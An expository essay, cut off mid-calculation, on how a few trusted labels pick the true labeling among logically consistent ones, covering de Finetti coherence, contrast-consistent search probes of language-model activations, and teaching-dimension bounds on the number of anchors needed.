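# How a few labeled examples select the true labeling among logically consistent ones

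## Consistent labelings and why consistency does not choose among them

Developers usually train and test language models on questions with known answers. Because some answers are unknown or too expensive to check, researchers have looked for training signals that don't need an answer key. Logical consistency is an obvious candidate. If a model rates both a statement and its negation as probably true, it has made a mistake, and we can detect it without knowing which of the two is true. But a set of statements can usually be labeled true or false in several consistent ways, only one of which is correct. A few trusted labels can identify the correct one. A set of six statements is enough to show the problem exactly.

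### Six statements about a bridge

- s1: The bridge opened before 1900.
- s2: The bridge opened in 1900 or later.
- s3: The bridge opened in 1899 or earlier.
- s4: The bridge opened after 1899.
- s5: The bridge is steel.
- s6: The bridge is not steel.

A *labeling* assigns true or false to every statement in a set, so six statements have 2⁶ = 64 labelings. A *constraint* is a rule linking statements. This example has four constraints, each requiring exactly one statement in a pair to be true: (s1, s2), (s2, s3), (s3, s4), and (s5, s6). A labeling that violates no constraint is *coherent*.

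Here 1 means true and 0 means false. The label for s2 must be the opposite of the label for s1, so s3 must then match s1, and s4 must match s2. The first four labels must therefore be 1010 or 0101. The last two can be 10 or 01, and no constraint connects them to the first four, so 2 × 2 = 4 of the 64 labelings are coherent. Suppose the bridge in fact opened in 1890 and is steel.

| Labeling (s1 to s6) | Opening | Material | Statements mislabeled |
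|---|---|---|---|
| 101010 (the truth) | before 1900 | steel | 0 |
| 101001 | before 1900 | not steel | 2 |
| 010110 | 1900 or later | steel | 4 |
| 010101 | 1900 or later | not steel | 6 |

The constraints reduce six yes-or-no choices to two, but they don't determine those two. The last labeling in the table satisfies every constraint even though every label in it is wrong.

An *anchor* is a statement with a label that comes from outside the set and that the trainer trusts to some degree. If someone looks up the opening date and marks s1 true, this rules out the two labelings with the late date.

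### Coherent probabilities

Models tend to give probabilities rather than true-or-false labels, so let p1 to p6 be the probabilities that a model assigns to the six statements. In 1931, the mathematician Bruno de Finetti used a betting test to work out when such probabilities are consistent with one another. *De Finetti for Mathematics Undergraduates* (Mundici, 2021) gives a proof of his result that requires little more than high-school mathematics.

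A bookmaker posts each probability as the price of a bet that pays 1 if the statement is true, and must buy or sell any quantity of these bets at that price. The prices are incoherent if a bettor can choose bets that guarantee a profit. Say the model gives 0.7 to "the bridge is steel" and 0.6 to "the bridge is not steel". A bettor who sells the bookmaker one bet on each statement collects 1.30, pays out 1 whatever the bridge is made of, and keeps 0.30.

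De Finetti's theorem states that prices are safe from such a bettor exactly when they are a mixture of coherent labelings. A mixture gives each coherent labeling a non-negative weight, with the weights summing to 1, and the probability of a statement is the total weight of the labelings that mark it true. If the prices are a mixture, the bettor's profit, averaged over the labelings with those same weights, is zero, so it cannot be positive under every labeling. To prove the converse, Mundici sets up a table with a row for each possible state of the facts and a column for each statement. Each cell contains the price minus the truth value (1 or 0). By Paul Gordan's theorem on matrices, either some choice of stakes makes the bookmaker lose in every row, or some non-negative weights on the rows make the weighted sum of every column zero. Those weights, scaled to sum to 1, are the mixture.

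By the theorem, the coherent sets of probabilities are the mixtures of the coherent labelings. Together they form the labelings' convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) draws this region for the three statements "it is warm", "it is rainy" and "it is warm and rainy" as a tetrahedron, with one corner for each way the weather can turn out. Corners and coherent labelings always match in this way. Any mixture of different labelings gives a fractional probability to some statement on which they disagree, so no labeling is a mixture of others, and each is a corner, or *vertex*, of the region.

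For the bridge the region is flatter. The four constraints become four equations, p1 + p2 = 1, p2 + p3 = 1, p3 + p4 = 1 and p5 + p6 = 1, and every solution has the form

(a, 1 − a, a, 1 − a, b, 1 − b),

where a is the probability that the bridge opened before 1900 and b the probability that it is steel. Each can take any value from 0 to 1 regardless of the other. Plotted against a and b, the coherent probabilities fill a square, and the four labelings in the table sit at its corners, with the truth at a = 1, b = 1. (Measured in the original six dimensions the figure is a rectangle with sides 2 and √2, because four statements move with a and only two with b. Nothing below depends on that.)

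Making probabilities coherent, or logically consistent, can improve their accuracy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* proves a 1998 theorem of James M. Joyce that, for a broad class of accuracy measures, every incoherent set of probabilities has a coherent alternative that is more accurate whatever the facts are. For example, if the probability that a bridge is steel is set at 0.7 and the probability that it is not at 0.6, the nearest coherent pair is 0.55 and 0.45. Moving to that pair cuts the squared error from 0.45 to 0.405 if the bridge is steel, and from 0.65 to 0.605 if it is not. This supports consistency as a training goal, but because the gain is 0.045 in both cases, it gives no evidence about whether the bridge is steel.

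The second half of the theorem is that if a set of probabilities is coherent, no other set does at least as well under every coherent labeling. Once a model is on the square, any further move brings it closer to some labeling and takes it further from another, so whether a training signal that keeps moving it helps depends on which labeling is true.

### Adding a reward for confidence

Coherence alone does not even force a model to commit itself. The center of the square, where every statement gets probability 1/2, satisfies all four equations. A natural remedy is to reward confidence as well, for instance with the sum

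R = (p1 − 1/2)² + (p2 − 1/2)² + … + (p6 − 1/2)².

Contrast-consistent search, a method for reading true-or-false answers off a model's internal activations, also combines a demand for consistency with a demand for confidence.

Each term of R is at most 1/4, and it reaches 1/4 only when the probability is 0 or 1. The largest possible total for six statements is therefore 6/4 = 1.5, and a coherent model reaches it only by giving every statement probability 0 or 1, which puts it at a vertex. Every vertex scores the same 1.5. On the square the formula reduces to

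R = 4(a − 1/2)² + 2(b − 1/2)²,

which is 0 at the center, 1 where the model is sure of the date and undecided about the material, and 1.5 at all four corners. Nothing in the argument is special to bridges or to the number six. With n statements and any constraints that at least one labeling satisfies, R has its maximum of n/4 at every coherent labeling and nowhere else in the region. Nor does squaring matter much. Any measure of confidence that applies the same formula to every statement, treats p and 1 − p alike and peaks at certainty produces the same tie.

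Suppose the model starts with a = 0.55 and b = 0.40, a slight lean toward the early date and a slightly larger one against steel. Training follows the slope of R, which moves each number away from 1/2. So a rises to 1, b falls to 0, and training ends at 101001, with the model certain of the correct date and the wrong material. If it had started at a = 0.55 and b = 0.60, it would have ended at the true labeling. The slope leads from inside each quarter of the square to that quarter's corner, so the starting point determines which corner the model reaches.

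The starting point need not be arbitrary. A model already trained on a lot of text about bridges may well favor the right answers before this training begins, and strengthening that tendency would then give good answers. Their accuracy would come from what the model had already learned. If it had favored the wrong answers instead, the same training would have made it just as certain of them, with an equally good score.

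The three false labelings in the table are *rival labelings*, which are coherent but false labelings that the training score ranks at least as high as the true one.

### Symmetry

These ties come from symmetries of the problem, which one can often spot without computing any score. A *symmetry* is a change of labels that turns coherent labelings into coherent labelings and leaves the training score unchanged. Flipping s1 to s4 together is a symmetry of the example. It exchanges 1010 with 0101, so each neighboring pair still has exactly one true member. It also replaces p by 1 − p in four terms of R, which leaves R unchanged because (1 − p − 1/2)² equals (p − 1/2)². On the square, this flip is a reflection that sends a to 1 − a. Flipping s1 alone is not a symmetry, because s1 and s2 would then have the same label.

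Flipping s5 and s6 together is also a symmetry, as is flipping all six statements. These flips can turn any of the four coherent labelings into any other, so a training procedure that uses only the constraints and R cannot distinguish the four. If training reaches the true labeling from one starting point, it reaches a different coherent labeling from the mirrored starting point. If the starting point is equally likely to fall in any quarter of the square, training finds the true labeling one time in four.

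Adding more statements of the same kind does not make a consistent labeling more likely to be the true one. A trainer could add a hundred paraphrases of "the bridge opened before 1900", each with its negation, and all their labels could still be flipped together without creating an inconsistency. The same concern applies to majority-vote training, which rewards a model for agreeing with its own most common answer.

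A constraint of a different kind can break a symmetry. Suppose an engineer knows that every bridge on this line built before 1900 is steel, which gives the rule "if s1, then s5". The labeling 101001 now violates a constraint, so the square loses that corner and becomes a triangle. Flipping s1 through s4 is no longer a symmetry, since it would turn the coherent 010101 into the forbidden 101001. The three remaining labelings still score 1.5 each, so the new rule eliminates a rival without helping R choose among the rest. R can therefore produce ties even without a symmetry that guarantees them.

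### The same objection in philosophy

Philosophers have debated this difficulty in discussing the coherence theory of truth, which holds that a proposition is true if it coheres with some specified set of propositions. Bertrand Russell objected, in an essay he reprinted in *Philosophical Essays* (1910), that a system of false propositions might be just as coherent as the true one, and that the false proposition "Bishop Stubbs was hanged for murder" could belong to such a system. Candlish and Damnjanovic, in *The Coherence Theory of Truth*, doubt that any of the philosophers usually called coherence theorists held the view Russell attacked. One standard reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth* sets out, is that truth means coherence with what people actually believe, and nobody believes the system that includes the hanging. This reply doesn't help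 someone training a model, because the model will give whichever labeling training reaches. In his 1912 chapter *Truth and Falsehood*, Russell still counted coherence as an important test once some truth is already known, and an anchor's role is roughly to supply that known truth.

Another reply was to require input from observation. Laurence BonJour, who was defending a coherence theory of justification, not of truth, demanded that a justified system contain beliefs that arise spontaneously, as perceptions do, and that are likely to be true according to the system itself. BonJour (1997), in *Haack on Justification and Experience*, conceded that this fails, because if only the system itself specifies that such beliefs occur, indefinitely many rival systems can specify the same thing. *Coherentism Discomposed* presents the problem as a dilemma: the requirement either fails to guarantee any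 input from experience or abandons coherentism. To see why in the bridge example, we can add to the original six statements a statement s7, "a surveyor checked the records and found that the bridge opened before 1900", with the rule "if s7, then s1". The number of coherent labelings rises from four to six, and in two of them the bridge dates from the twentieth century and no surveyor found otherwise. A report of an observation is one more statement to label, unless something outside the set fixes its label.

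### What anchors have to do

The number of anchors needed to leave only the true labeling depends on how many other labels each anchor determines through the constraints. De Finetti also showed that once some statements have probabilities, the coherent values for any other statement form an interval. Setting p1 = 1 shrinks the interval for s3 to the single value 1, but the interval for s5 still runs from 0 to 1.

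An error in an anchor spreads through the constraints. If the person who looks up the date misreads it and marks s1 false, s2, s3 and s4 also get wrong labels, without breaking any rule that could reveal the mistake. More anchors on those statements could reveal it, unless they all come from the same misprinted guidebook.

And are weak anchors enough, when the only available supervisor knows less about bridges than the model does?

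## Which labelings stay tied without labels, and which are only nearly tied

The four labelings of the bridge tie on the training score, but what a language model has already learned from text makes some ways of sorting statements easier to find than others. Whether the true labeling and a rival with the same score are equally easy to find therefore depends on the rival. If the rival is the truth with every label flipped, the tie can be an exact symmetry. If the rival tracks some other property of the statements, such as what a character in the text believes, training tends toward whichever of the two the model's earlier training made more prominent. Both cases occur in contrast-consistent search, which researchers have studied closely since 2022.

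### The sign of a truth direction

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced the method to answer yes-no questions from a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They write each question twice, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and record the activations for both versions. From each they subtract the average over all versions with the same ending, which removes most of the difference between the words "Yes" and "No" themselves. Then they train a probe, a small classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activations and converts it to a number between 0 and 1. The weights define a direction in the space of activations. If p+ and p− are the probe's outputs for the "Yes" and "No" versions, training minimizes the average over all questions of

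L = (1 − p+ − p−)² + min(p+, p−)².

Neither term in the formula uses the correct answers. The first is a consistency requirement, like p5 + p6 = 1 for the bridge, and the second penalizes unconfident outputs. Outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 meet the consistency requirement but get a penalty of 0.25 from the second term, while outputs of 1 and 0 get no penalty.

Replacing each p with 1 − p changes the first bracket to 1 − (1 − p+) − (1 − p−), which is the old bracket with its sign reversed, so its square stays the same. If p+ + p− = 1, the replacement also swaps the values of p+ and p−, which leaves their minimum, and so the second term, unchanged. For example, outputs of 0.9 and 0.1 have a loss of 0.01, and so do outputs of 0.1 and 0.9, which give the opposite answer. A probe of this kind can always produce the opposite labeling, because reversing the sign of all its weights and its constant turns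 every p into 1 − p.

Replacing each output p with 1 − p can change the loss when the two outputs do not sum to 1. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.3 give a loss of 0.13, but replacing them with 0.1 and 0.7 gives 0.05. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) attributes this difference to an unmotivated preference for low outputs, and removes it by taking the minimum over p+, p−, 1 − p+ and 1 − p−. The preference doesn't help identify the true labeling, because swapping p+ and p− also reverses the answer and never changes even the original loss.

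Someone has to choose the direction's sign, meaning which end stands for "true". Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways on the test questions and kept the better accuracy. Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, did the same, and Farquhar and colleagues used the correct answers to set the sign. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, chose the sign that better ranked true statements above false ones. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) describes a related method that sets the sign by majority vote over labeled examples.

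Using labels to choose each probe's orientation affects the reported accuracies. In the comparison by Fry and colleagues, untrained probes with random weights averaged 64% accuracy, against 71% for contrast-consistent search. Without labels to orient them, random probes would average 50%, since a direction and its opposite are equally likely. The labels supply only one bit of information per probe, and in practice a few labeled questions would usually be enough to determine it. But reversing a probe that is 71% accurate lowers its accuracy to 29%.

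Burns and colleagues suggest that statements joined by "and" could in principle settle the sign without labels. If the first half of "the bridge opened before 1900 and is not steel" is true and the second half is false, the whole is false. A probe that tracks truth labels the first half, second half and whole as true, false, false. The reversed probe labels them false, true, true, which breaks the rule that a conjunction is true only if both halves are. This method works if the probe is as reliable on compound statements as on simple ones. It doesn't exclude other labelings that follow this rule, such as the beliefs of a logical but misinformed person.

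One could instead orient the probe by its agreement with the model's own answers, which were right 67.2% of the time on average in the same experiments. What the model had learned from text would then break the tie. But Burns and colleagues designed the method for cases where a model's outputs are unreliable, and in those cases the orientation would be unreliable too.

### Any yes-or-no feature can reach the lowest loss

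Farquhar and colleagues proved that labelings other than truth and its opposite can also have a low loss, so the problem is larger than an unknown sign. Let h be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, for instance 1 if the question contains an even number of letters and 0 otherwise. Set p+ = h and p− = 1 − h. The first term of the loss is then (1 − h − 1 + h)² = 0. The second term is also 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0. The loss is therefore at its minimum when the answers follow h.

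With n questions there are 2ⁿ such rules, one for each coherent labeling of the n pairs.

A second theorem covers probes that are not perfectly confident. Given any probe and any set of answers, we can replace p by 1 − p in both outputs on each question where the probe's answer differs from the chosen one. With the corrected loss, these replacements don't change the total, so every set of answers can be produced with the same loss as the original probe.

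Farquhar and colleagues point out that these theorems don't show that training finds such probes, or that a weighted sum of activations can express them. The same weights apply to every question, so a linear probe cannot in general set each answer independently. How many labelings this rules out depends on the amount of data. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, note that there can easily be fewer training examples than activation dimensions. With fewer equations than unknowns, some set of weights can typically produce almost any labeling of the training questions.

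Most of those labelings would be useless on new questions, and training is unlikely to end at an arbitrary one. The theorems therefore don't determine which feature a probe will find. They do show that consistency under negation cannot single out truth, which removes one reason to expect the probe to find it.

### Distracting words and a stated opinion

To see which features training finds, Farquhar and colleagues added competing features to their data. Most of their main results come from Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. In one experiment, which involved classifying movie reviews as positive or negative, they appended "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the other half. They then ran contrast-consistent search 50 times, starting from different random weights. They also tried two simpler methods: principal component analysis, which finds the directions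 along which data vary most, and k-means, which divides data into clusters.

On the original prompts, all three methods classified most reviews correctly. With the extra words, their accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than guessing. The simpler methods sorted the prompts by the extra word with high accuracy, and many of the contrast-consistent probes did so with 100% accuracy.

A probe that uses the extra word can pass a consistency test, even though both versions of a prompt contain the same word, because it combines the word with the appended answer. Its output is high for "positive" with "Banana" and for "negative" with "Shed", and low for the other two combinations. This is the construction in the first theorem, with h indicating which word is present.

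Real datasets are unlikely to contain anything so crude. A more realistic version of the experiment introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and gave her a randomly assigned opinion of each review. The methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but not the review's sentiment. Stating her opinion once was enough to produce this effect in Chinchilla and in T5, an earlier Google model. For a version of T5 with additional training on following instructions, the experimenters had to repeat the opinion to get a similarly clear effect.

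The probes may not have tracked a belief. Farquhar and colleagues say that a feature that only registers whether the stated opinion and the appended answer are the same word would explain the results equally well. Either way, the probes found the wrong feature for someone who wanted to know about the review.

The activations still contained information about the reviews. In a plot of the three main components, the prompts formed two large groups by Alice's opinion, and each group had subgroups by sentiment. Logistic regression, a standard classifier that does use labels, also worked well in all the experiments, but Farquhar and colleagues report its accuracy on its own training examples. This makes the result weaker evidence, because with enough dimensions a classifier can fit its training examples whatever information the activations contain.

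Another experiment came closer to an exact tie. The prompt showed Alice naming the topics of short texts correctly, except for texts about companies, where she gave wrong answers because she disliked capitalism. It never stated her answer for the text being tested. Almost half of the contrast-consistent probes gave Alice's wrong answers on the company texts while doing well on other topics. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting weights, just as the starting point on the bridge's square determined which corner training reached. The two simpler methods stayed accurate on the company texts.

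Farquhar and colleagues had set the sign of each probe using labels only for texts that were not about companies. Alice's answers are correct on those texts, so the labels fixed the sign but did not show whether a probe matched Alice's answers or the correct ones. A labeled company text would have shown this, because it is a *separating example*, a statement on which the true labeling and a given rival disagree.

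### How often truth is the most prominent feature

*Salience* is how readily a model sorts examples by a feature when no labels indicate which feature its trainers intend. A defender of label-free methods can accept the theorems and still argue that truth is usually salient, so training finds it without labels.

Burns and colleagues took the difference between the activations for the two versions of each question and classified questions by the first principal component of those differences, the direction along which they vary most. This procedure has no consistency term, yet it averaged 70.1% accuracy, against 71.2% for contrast-consistent search. Truth was therefore prominent in many of their datasets, and the consistency requirement added little.

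Schouten and Bloem tested the two terms of the loss separately, using Llama 2 7B. On five datasets where the full method did well, probes trained on the confidence term alone averaged between 81% and 100%, while probes trained on the consistency term alone averaged between 60% and 70%. Their explanation is that the confidence term favors salient features, because for weights of a given size, a probe's outputs can approach 0 and 1 only along a direction in which the activations vary a lot.

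In a real model, unlike on the bridge's square, some corners are therefore easier to reach than others.

Schouten and Bloem also measured how well single principal components classify statements in nine datasets. They read the activations at the answer word or at the period after it. The table gives the accuracy of the first component and of the best among the first five.

| Dataset | Answer word: first | Answer word: best | Period: first | Period: best |
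|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100% | 100% (1st) | 56% | 94% (4th) |
| Spanish–English translations | 98% | 98% (1st) | 99% | 99% (1st) |
| Cities and countries | 99% | 99% (1st) | 51% | 97% (2nd) |
| Amazon reviews | 94% | 94% (1st) | 53% | 92% (2nd) |
| IMDb reviews | 87% | 87% (1st) | 87% | 87% (1st) |
| Science questions (EntailmentBank) | 82% | 82% (1st) | 86% | 86% (1st) |
| Picture descriptions (SNLI) | 77% | 77% (1st, 3rd) | 81% | 81% (1st) |
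| Causes and effects (COPA) | 54% | 71% (2nd) | 49% | 65% (5th) |
| Textual entailment (RTE) | 49% | 68% (2nd) | 58% | 66% (2nd) |

The first component matches the correct labels well in seven of the nine datasets at the answer word, but in only four at the period, although the statements are the same. On the cities data, the first component's accuracy falls from 99% at the answer word to chance at the period, one token later, where the second component reaches 97%.

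In COPA, which asks for the more plausible cause or effect of an event, the rival occurred naturally. Schouten and Bloem used their own method to rank directions by how consistently the two versions of a question differ along them. The top-ranked direction sorted answers by whether they described something good or bad. For example, after "The host served dinner to his guests", it separated "His guests were gracious" from "His guests went hungry". The second-ranked direction predicted the correct answer 70% of the time.

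The salient labeling is therefore often the true one, partly because of the datasets. The two versions of a question differ in little except the answer, so once the average difference between the answer words is removed, truth is a natural candidate for what remains. Fry and colleagues conclude that the method's success comes from these paired data more than from any particular loss.

The advantage is also easy to reverse. Canavan and colleagues found that adding a character's agreement to math solutions lowered the accuracy of most methods by over 10 percentage points. Newer methods that use no external labels should have the same weakness. One of them, internal coherence maximization, searches for consistent labels that a model can predict from one another (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, *Unsupervised Elicitation*).

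### Do only a few features behave like truth?

Collin Burns gives a different reply, which doesn't require truth to be the most salient feature. He argues that a model will consistently represent only a few features that behave like truth, and that researchers could find them all. One of them will be the model's own assessment of what is true. Identifying it then takes little information, only three bits if there are eight features and ten if there are 1,024. He also expects that researchers could supply those bits without human labels. If they did use labels, they could need more labels than bits, because a label on which all the remaining features agree doesn't narrow the choice.

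The argument for a small number is that a model that predicts text benefits from representing whether a statement is true and whether people would accept it, but seldom from representing what one particular person would think, unless the prompt mentions that person. Farquhar and colleagues disagree, arguing that the beliefs of political groups, cultures and many famous people also help to predict text from the internet.

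Their experiments with Alice don't settle the question, because the prompt introduced her and that is consistent with the argument. Sentiment in COPA is a better counterexample in one respect, because nobody added it deliberately. But it passes the consistency test only because the two answers in that dataset often differ in sentiment, and tests on more varied data could exclude it.

There is some evidence that a more general feature exists. Probes that Burns and colleagues trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across their datasets, slightly better than probes trained on each dataset separately. A feature specific to the reviews would not have transferred this well. Stricter consistency tests would therefore probably eliminate some candidates, but a sensible person's beliefs would remain because they are nearly as consistent as the truth. None of these experiments measured how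 many such features a model has.

Finding all the low-loss features is a separate problem. One proposal is to find one, then search for another that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Schouten and Bloem's ranking does something similar in a single calculation, and on COPA it placed truth second. On SNLI its scores decline gradually, so there is no obvious cutoff.

Requiring features to be uncorrelated could also exclude the most important rivals. Suppose half the statements in a set are true, and a labeling based on common belief also marks half of them true and agrees with the truth on 95% of them. Its correlation with the truth is 0.9, so a search for uncorrelated features would miss it.

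The list may also change with the wording of the prompt. Farquhar and colleagues got better accuracy from Chinchilla on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, after adding an instruction to interpret each question literally. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) reports that irrelevant context often changes a probe's output for a statement.

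The model's own assessment of what is true may not be among the features. Logistic regression with labels averaged 83.7% accuracy on test questions in the original experiments, so the activations do carry information about correct answers. But people wrote those answers, and on such questions a feature for what is true gives nearly the same labels as a feature for what well-informed people would say. With few or no examples that separate the two, a high score is not enough to tell which one a probe has found. Burns and colleagues also list as a limitation that the method needs a model that actively evaluates whether its input is true, and they do not know exactly when models do this.

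One proposal for the last step, supplying the missing bits without labels, is to use questions so hard that people have no opinion about the answers. A feature that represents human opinion should then give probabilities near 0.5, while a feature that represents the model's own assessment should give probabilities near 0 or 1 if the model knows the answers. Researchers could then tell the two features apart without knowing the answers themselves.

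However, this requires a probe's output to measure confidence, and Fry and colleagues found a case where it does not. They used one set of yes-no questions to train a probe on a model's encoder and another on its decoder. The encoder probe's outputs looked much more confident, but it was right on 52.3% of the questions, while the decoder probe was right on 97.8%. Fry and colleagues recommend that researchers stop treating the outputs as probabilities.

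Better-calibrated probes might fix that, but they would not help rule out a rival feature that also yields confident predictions on hard questions, such as one for what a simulated expert believes. If the expert is consistent but mistaken, the most direct way to exclude that feature is to get the correct answer to a question the expert gets wrong.

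## The number of correct anchors needed when constraints are exact

If every anchor is correct and every constraint holds without exception, a trainer needs just enough anchors to rule out every coherent labeling except the true one. A set of anchors that only one coherent labeling satisfies is called a *defining set*. Hatami and Maserrat use this term in *On the Computational Complexity of Defining Sets* for problems ranging from logic to graph coloring. For the steel bridge from 1890, marking s1 and s5 true gives a defining set, and so does marking s4 and s6 false. Marking s1 and s3 true does not, because both statements concern the date.

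*On the Complexity of Teaching* (Goldman and Kearns, 1992) considers a teacher who knows the true labeling and picks anchors for a learner. The learner may settle on any coherent labeling that fits the anchors, so the anchors must form a defining set. The *teaching dimension* is the size of the smallest defining set for the coherent labeling that is hardest to teach. For the bridge, the teaching dimension is 2.

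A trainer usually doesn't know the true labeling before looking up any labels. The trainer can either list in advance statements whose labels will identify the true labeling, whatever it is, or choose each statement after seeing the label of the previous one. Either method can take many more anchors than a teacher who already knows the true labeling needs.

### Bounds from the number of coherent labelings

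Let N be the number of coherent labelings. Goldman and Kearns observe that a teacher never needs more than N − 1 anchors. Each of the other N − 1 labelings differs from the true one on at least one statement, and an anchor on that statement rules it out.

A trainer who doesn't know the truth can also manage with N − 1 anchors, a result that goes back to J. A. Bondy. The trainer starts with all N labelings in one group and an empty list of statements. While any group contains two or more labelings, the trainer adds a statement on which two of them disagree and splits the groups according to its label. Each addition creates at least one more group, so every labeling is alone after at most N − 1 additions. Crowston, Gutin and colleagues (2012) discuss this bound and a lower bound of log₂ N, rounded up, in *Parameterized Study of the Test Cover Problem*.

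The lower bound follows from counting. A list of k statements can be labeled in at most 2ᵏ ways. The labels identify the truth in every case only if each of the N coherent labelings gives the list a different set of labels, so 2ᵏ must be at least N. Choosing each statement after seeing the earlier answers doesn't lower this bound in the worst case, because k answers still lead to at most 2ᵏ outcomes. A thousand coherent labelings therefore require at least 10 anchors, and a million require at least 20.

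A teacher who knows the truth can use fewer than log₂ N anchors. Suppose a bridge opened in one of the eight years from 1890 to 1897, and there is one statement for each year, exactly one of which is true. The teacher needs only one anchor, which labels the true statement as true. A trainer who has to fix the list of anchors in advance needs seven of the eight statements, because the trainer could not tell two omitted years apart.

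The list would be shorter if better statements were available. The labels of "it opened in 1894 or later", "it opened in an odd year" and "it opened in 1892, 1893, 1896 or 1897" would together identify the year, which matches log₂ 8 = 3. Goldman and Kearns use a construction of this kind to show that the teaching dimension can be 1 however large N is.

At least one coherent labeling has a defining set of at most log₂ N anchors. Moran, Shpilka and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching and compressing for low VC-dimension*, attribute this to a simple halving argument. We pick a statement on which the remaining labelings disagree, keep whichever side has fewer labelings, and repeat until one is left. Each step removes at least half of the remaining labelings. The last one left may not be the true labeling.

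The average over all labelings can be much higher. In *Witness sets for families of binary vectors*, Kushilevitz, Linial and colleagues proved that for any set of N labelings, the size of the smallest defining sets averages at most a constant times √N, and that some sets of labelings reach this rate. For N = 10,000, √N is 100, while log₂ N is about 13.

### When no statement is true

The upper bound of N − 1 anchors is sometimes the exact number needed. Suppose a city has 1,000 bridges and an engineer knows that at most one has a cracked beam. Each bridge gets one statement, "this bridge has a cracked beam", so there are 1,001 coherent labelings, one for each bridge that could have the crack and one with no crack.

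If bridge 412 has the crack, marking its statement true determines all the other labels, because at most one bridge is cracked. If no bridge has a crack, each anchor can only mark one statement false, which rules out one rival labeling. After 999 such anchors, the last bridge could still be cracked, so the defining set must contain all 1,000 statements. This is N − 1, where N is the number of consistent labelings.

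Zamaraeva (2015), in *On teaching sets of k-threshold functions*, calls a point *essential* if some rival differs from the truth only at that point. Every defining set must include every essential statement, and here all 1,000 are essential. The original bridge example has no essential statements, because any two of its coherent labelings differ on at least two statements. There, the trainer can choose among several equally small defining sets.

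This extreme case depends on a single labeling. Goldman and Kearns proved that if the teaching dimension is N − 1, removing one suitable labeling lowers it to 1. In the city example, that labeling is the one in which no bridge is cracked. If the engineer learns that some bridge is cracked, one anchor is enough, whichever bridge it is.

A learner that assumes there is no crack until someone points one out would need no anchors when there is no crack. Moran and colleagues describe a measure that allows for this, the recursive teaching dimension, which is 1 in examples of this kind. The learner in effect infers from the teacher's silence that there is no crack. That inference is sound only if the teacher knows where any crack is and would have reported it, so a trainer who has checked a few bridges at random cannot rely on it.

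### Parity constraints

Many constraints in the earlier examples are *parity constraints*, which specify whether the number of true statements in a group is odd or even. For example, "exactly one of these two is true" requires an odd number of true statements in a pair. If all the constraints are parity constraints, every coherent labeling needs the same number of anchors, which can be calculated with linear algebra.

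If we write each label as 0 or 1 and use arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0, each constraint is an equation, such as s1 + s2 = 1. The *rank* r of the constraints is the number that remain after discarding any that follow from the others. Given n statements, solving the equations expresses r of the labels in terms of the remaining n − r, which can take any values. There are therefore 2ⁿ⁻ʳ coherent labelings, and anchors on those n − r statements determine all the other labels.

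Fewer anchors cannot be enough. An anchor is itself an equation, such as s1 = 1, so it raises the rank by at most one. The equations have a single solution only when their rank is n. Starting from r, this takes at least n − r anchors, so

number of anchors needed = n − r.

For the bridge this is 6 − 4 = 2. Adding the constraint that exactly one of s1 and s4 is true would not change the result, because it already follows from the constraints on (s1, s2), (s2, s3) and (s3, s4).

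When every constraint links two statements, a diagram with a dot for each statement and a line for each constraint shows the rank. Statements connected by a path of lines form a *component*, and fixing one label in a component fixes all the others. Connecting m dots takes m − 1 lines, and any further lines are redundant if the constraints have a solution. A component of m statements therefore contributes m − 1 to the rank and needs one anchor. The bridge example has two components, one for the date and one for the material.

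In contrast-consistent search, n question pairs give 2n statements and n constraints, so by this count the labeling needs n anchors, one per question. A probe needs only a single bit because it applies the same weights to every question.

Counting components does not work for parity constraints on three or more statements. Take "bridge A is steel", "bridge B is steel" and "A and B are both steel or both not steel". The number of true statements among these three is always odd. This constraint connects all three statements into one component, but it has rank 1, so they need 3 − 1 = 2 anchors.

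With parity constraints, it also doesn't matter which undetermined statement the trainer labels next. Suppose a rival labeling fits all the anchors so far but disagrees with the truth on some statement s. Flipping every label on which the two disagree turns any consistent labeling into another consistent one and leaves the anchored labels unchanged. This pairs each remaining labeling with another that gives s the opposite label, so an anchor on s removes exactly half of them. Goldman and Kearns use a similar pairing to prove that the teaching dimension is at most about log₂ N when the "exclusive or" of any two labelings in the set is also in the set.

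### Adding an implication

The rule "if s1, then s5", which rules out 101001, is not a parity constraint, and the three labelings it leaves need different numbers of anchors:

| True labeling | Opening and material | Smallest defining set |
|---|---|---|
| 101010 | before 1900, steel | s1 true |
| 010101 | 1900 or later, not steel | s5 false |
| 010110 | 1900 or later, steel | s1 false and s5 true |

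Marking s1 true now also settles the material, since an early bridge must be steel. Marking s5 false settles the date, since a bridge that isn't steel must be late. The third labeling, a late steel bridge, still needs two anchors, because a late bridge may or may not be steel and a steel bridge could have either date.

A constraint that the true labeling satisfies can never increase the number of anchors needed to identify that labeling, because the constraint only removes other candidates. Here it reduces that number from two to one for two of the labelings, but the teaching dimension remains two.

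The number of lookups now depends on what the trainer checks first. For the steel bridge from 1890, a trainer who checks the date first needs only one lookup, while one who checks the material first still has to check the date. If the three labelings are equally likely, either order takes 5/3 lookups on average.

### Chosen and random anchors

Trainers often label a random sample because they don't know how the constraints connect the statements. Suppose there are 100 components of equal size, each needing one anchor. Someone who knows the components can label one statement in each, so 100 anchors suffice whatever the true labeling is.

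If each anchor instead falls on a random statement, some land in components that already have one. When j components remain unlabeled, a random anchor reaches one of them with probability j/100, which takes 100/j anchors on average. Adding these waiting times for j from 100 down to 1 gives

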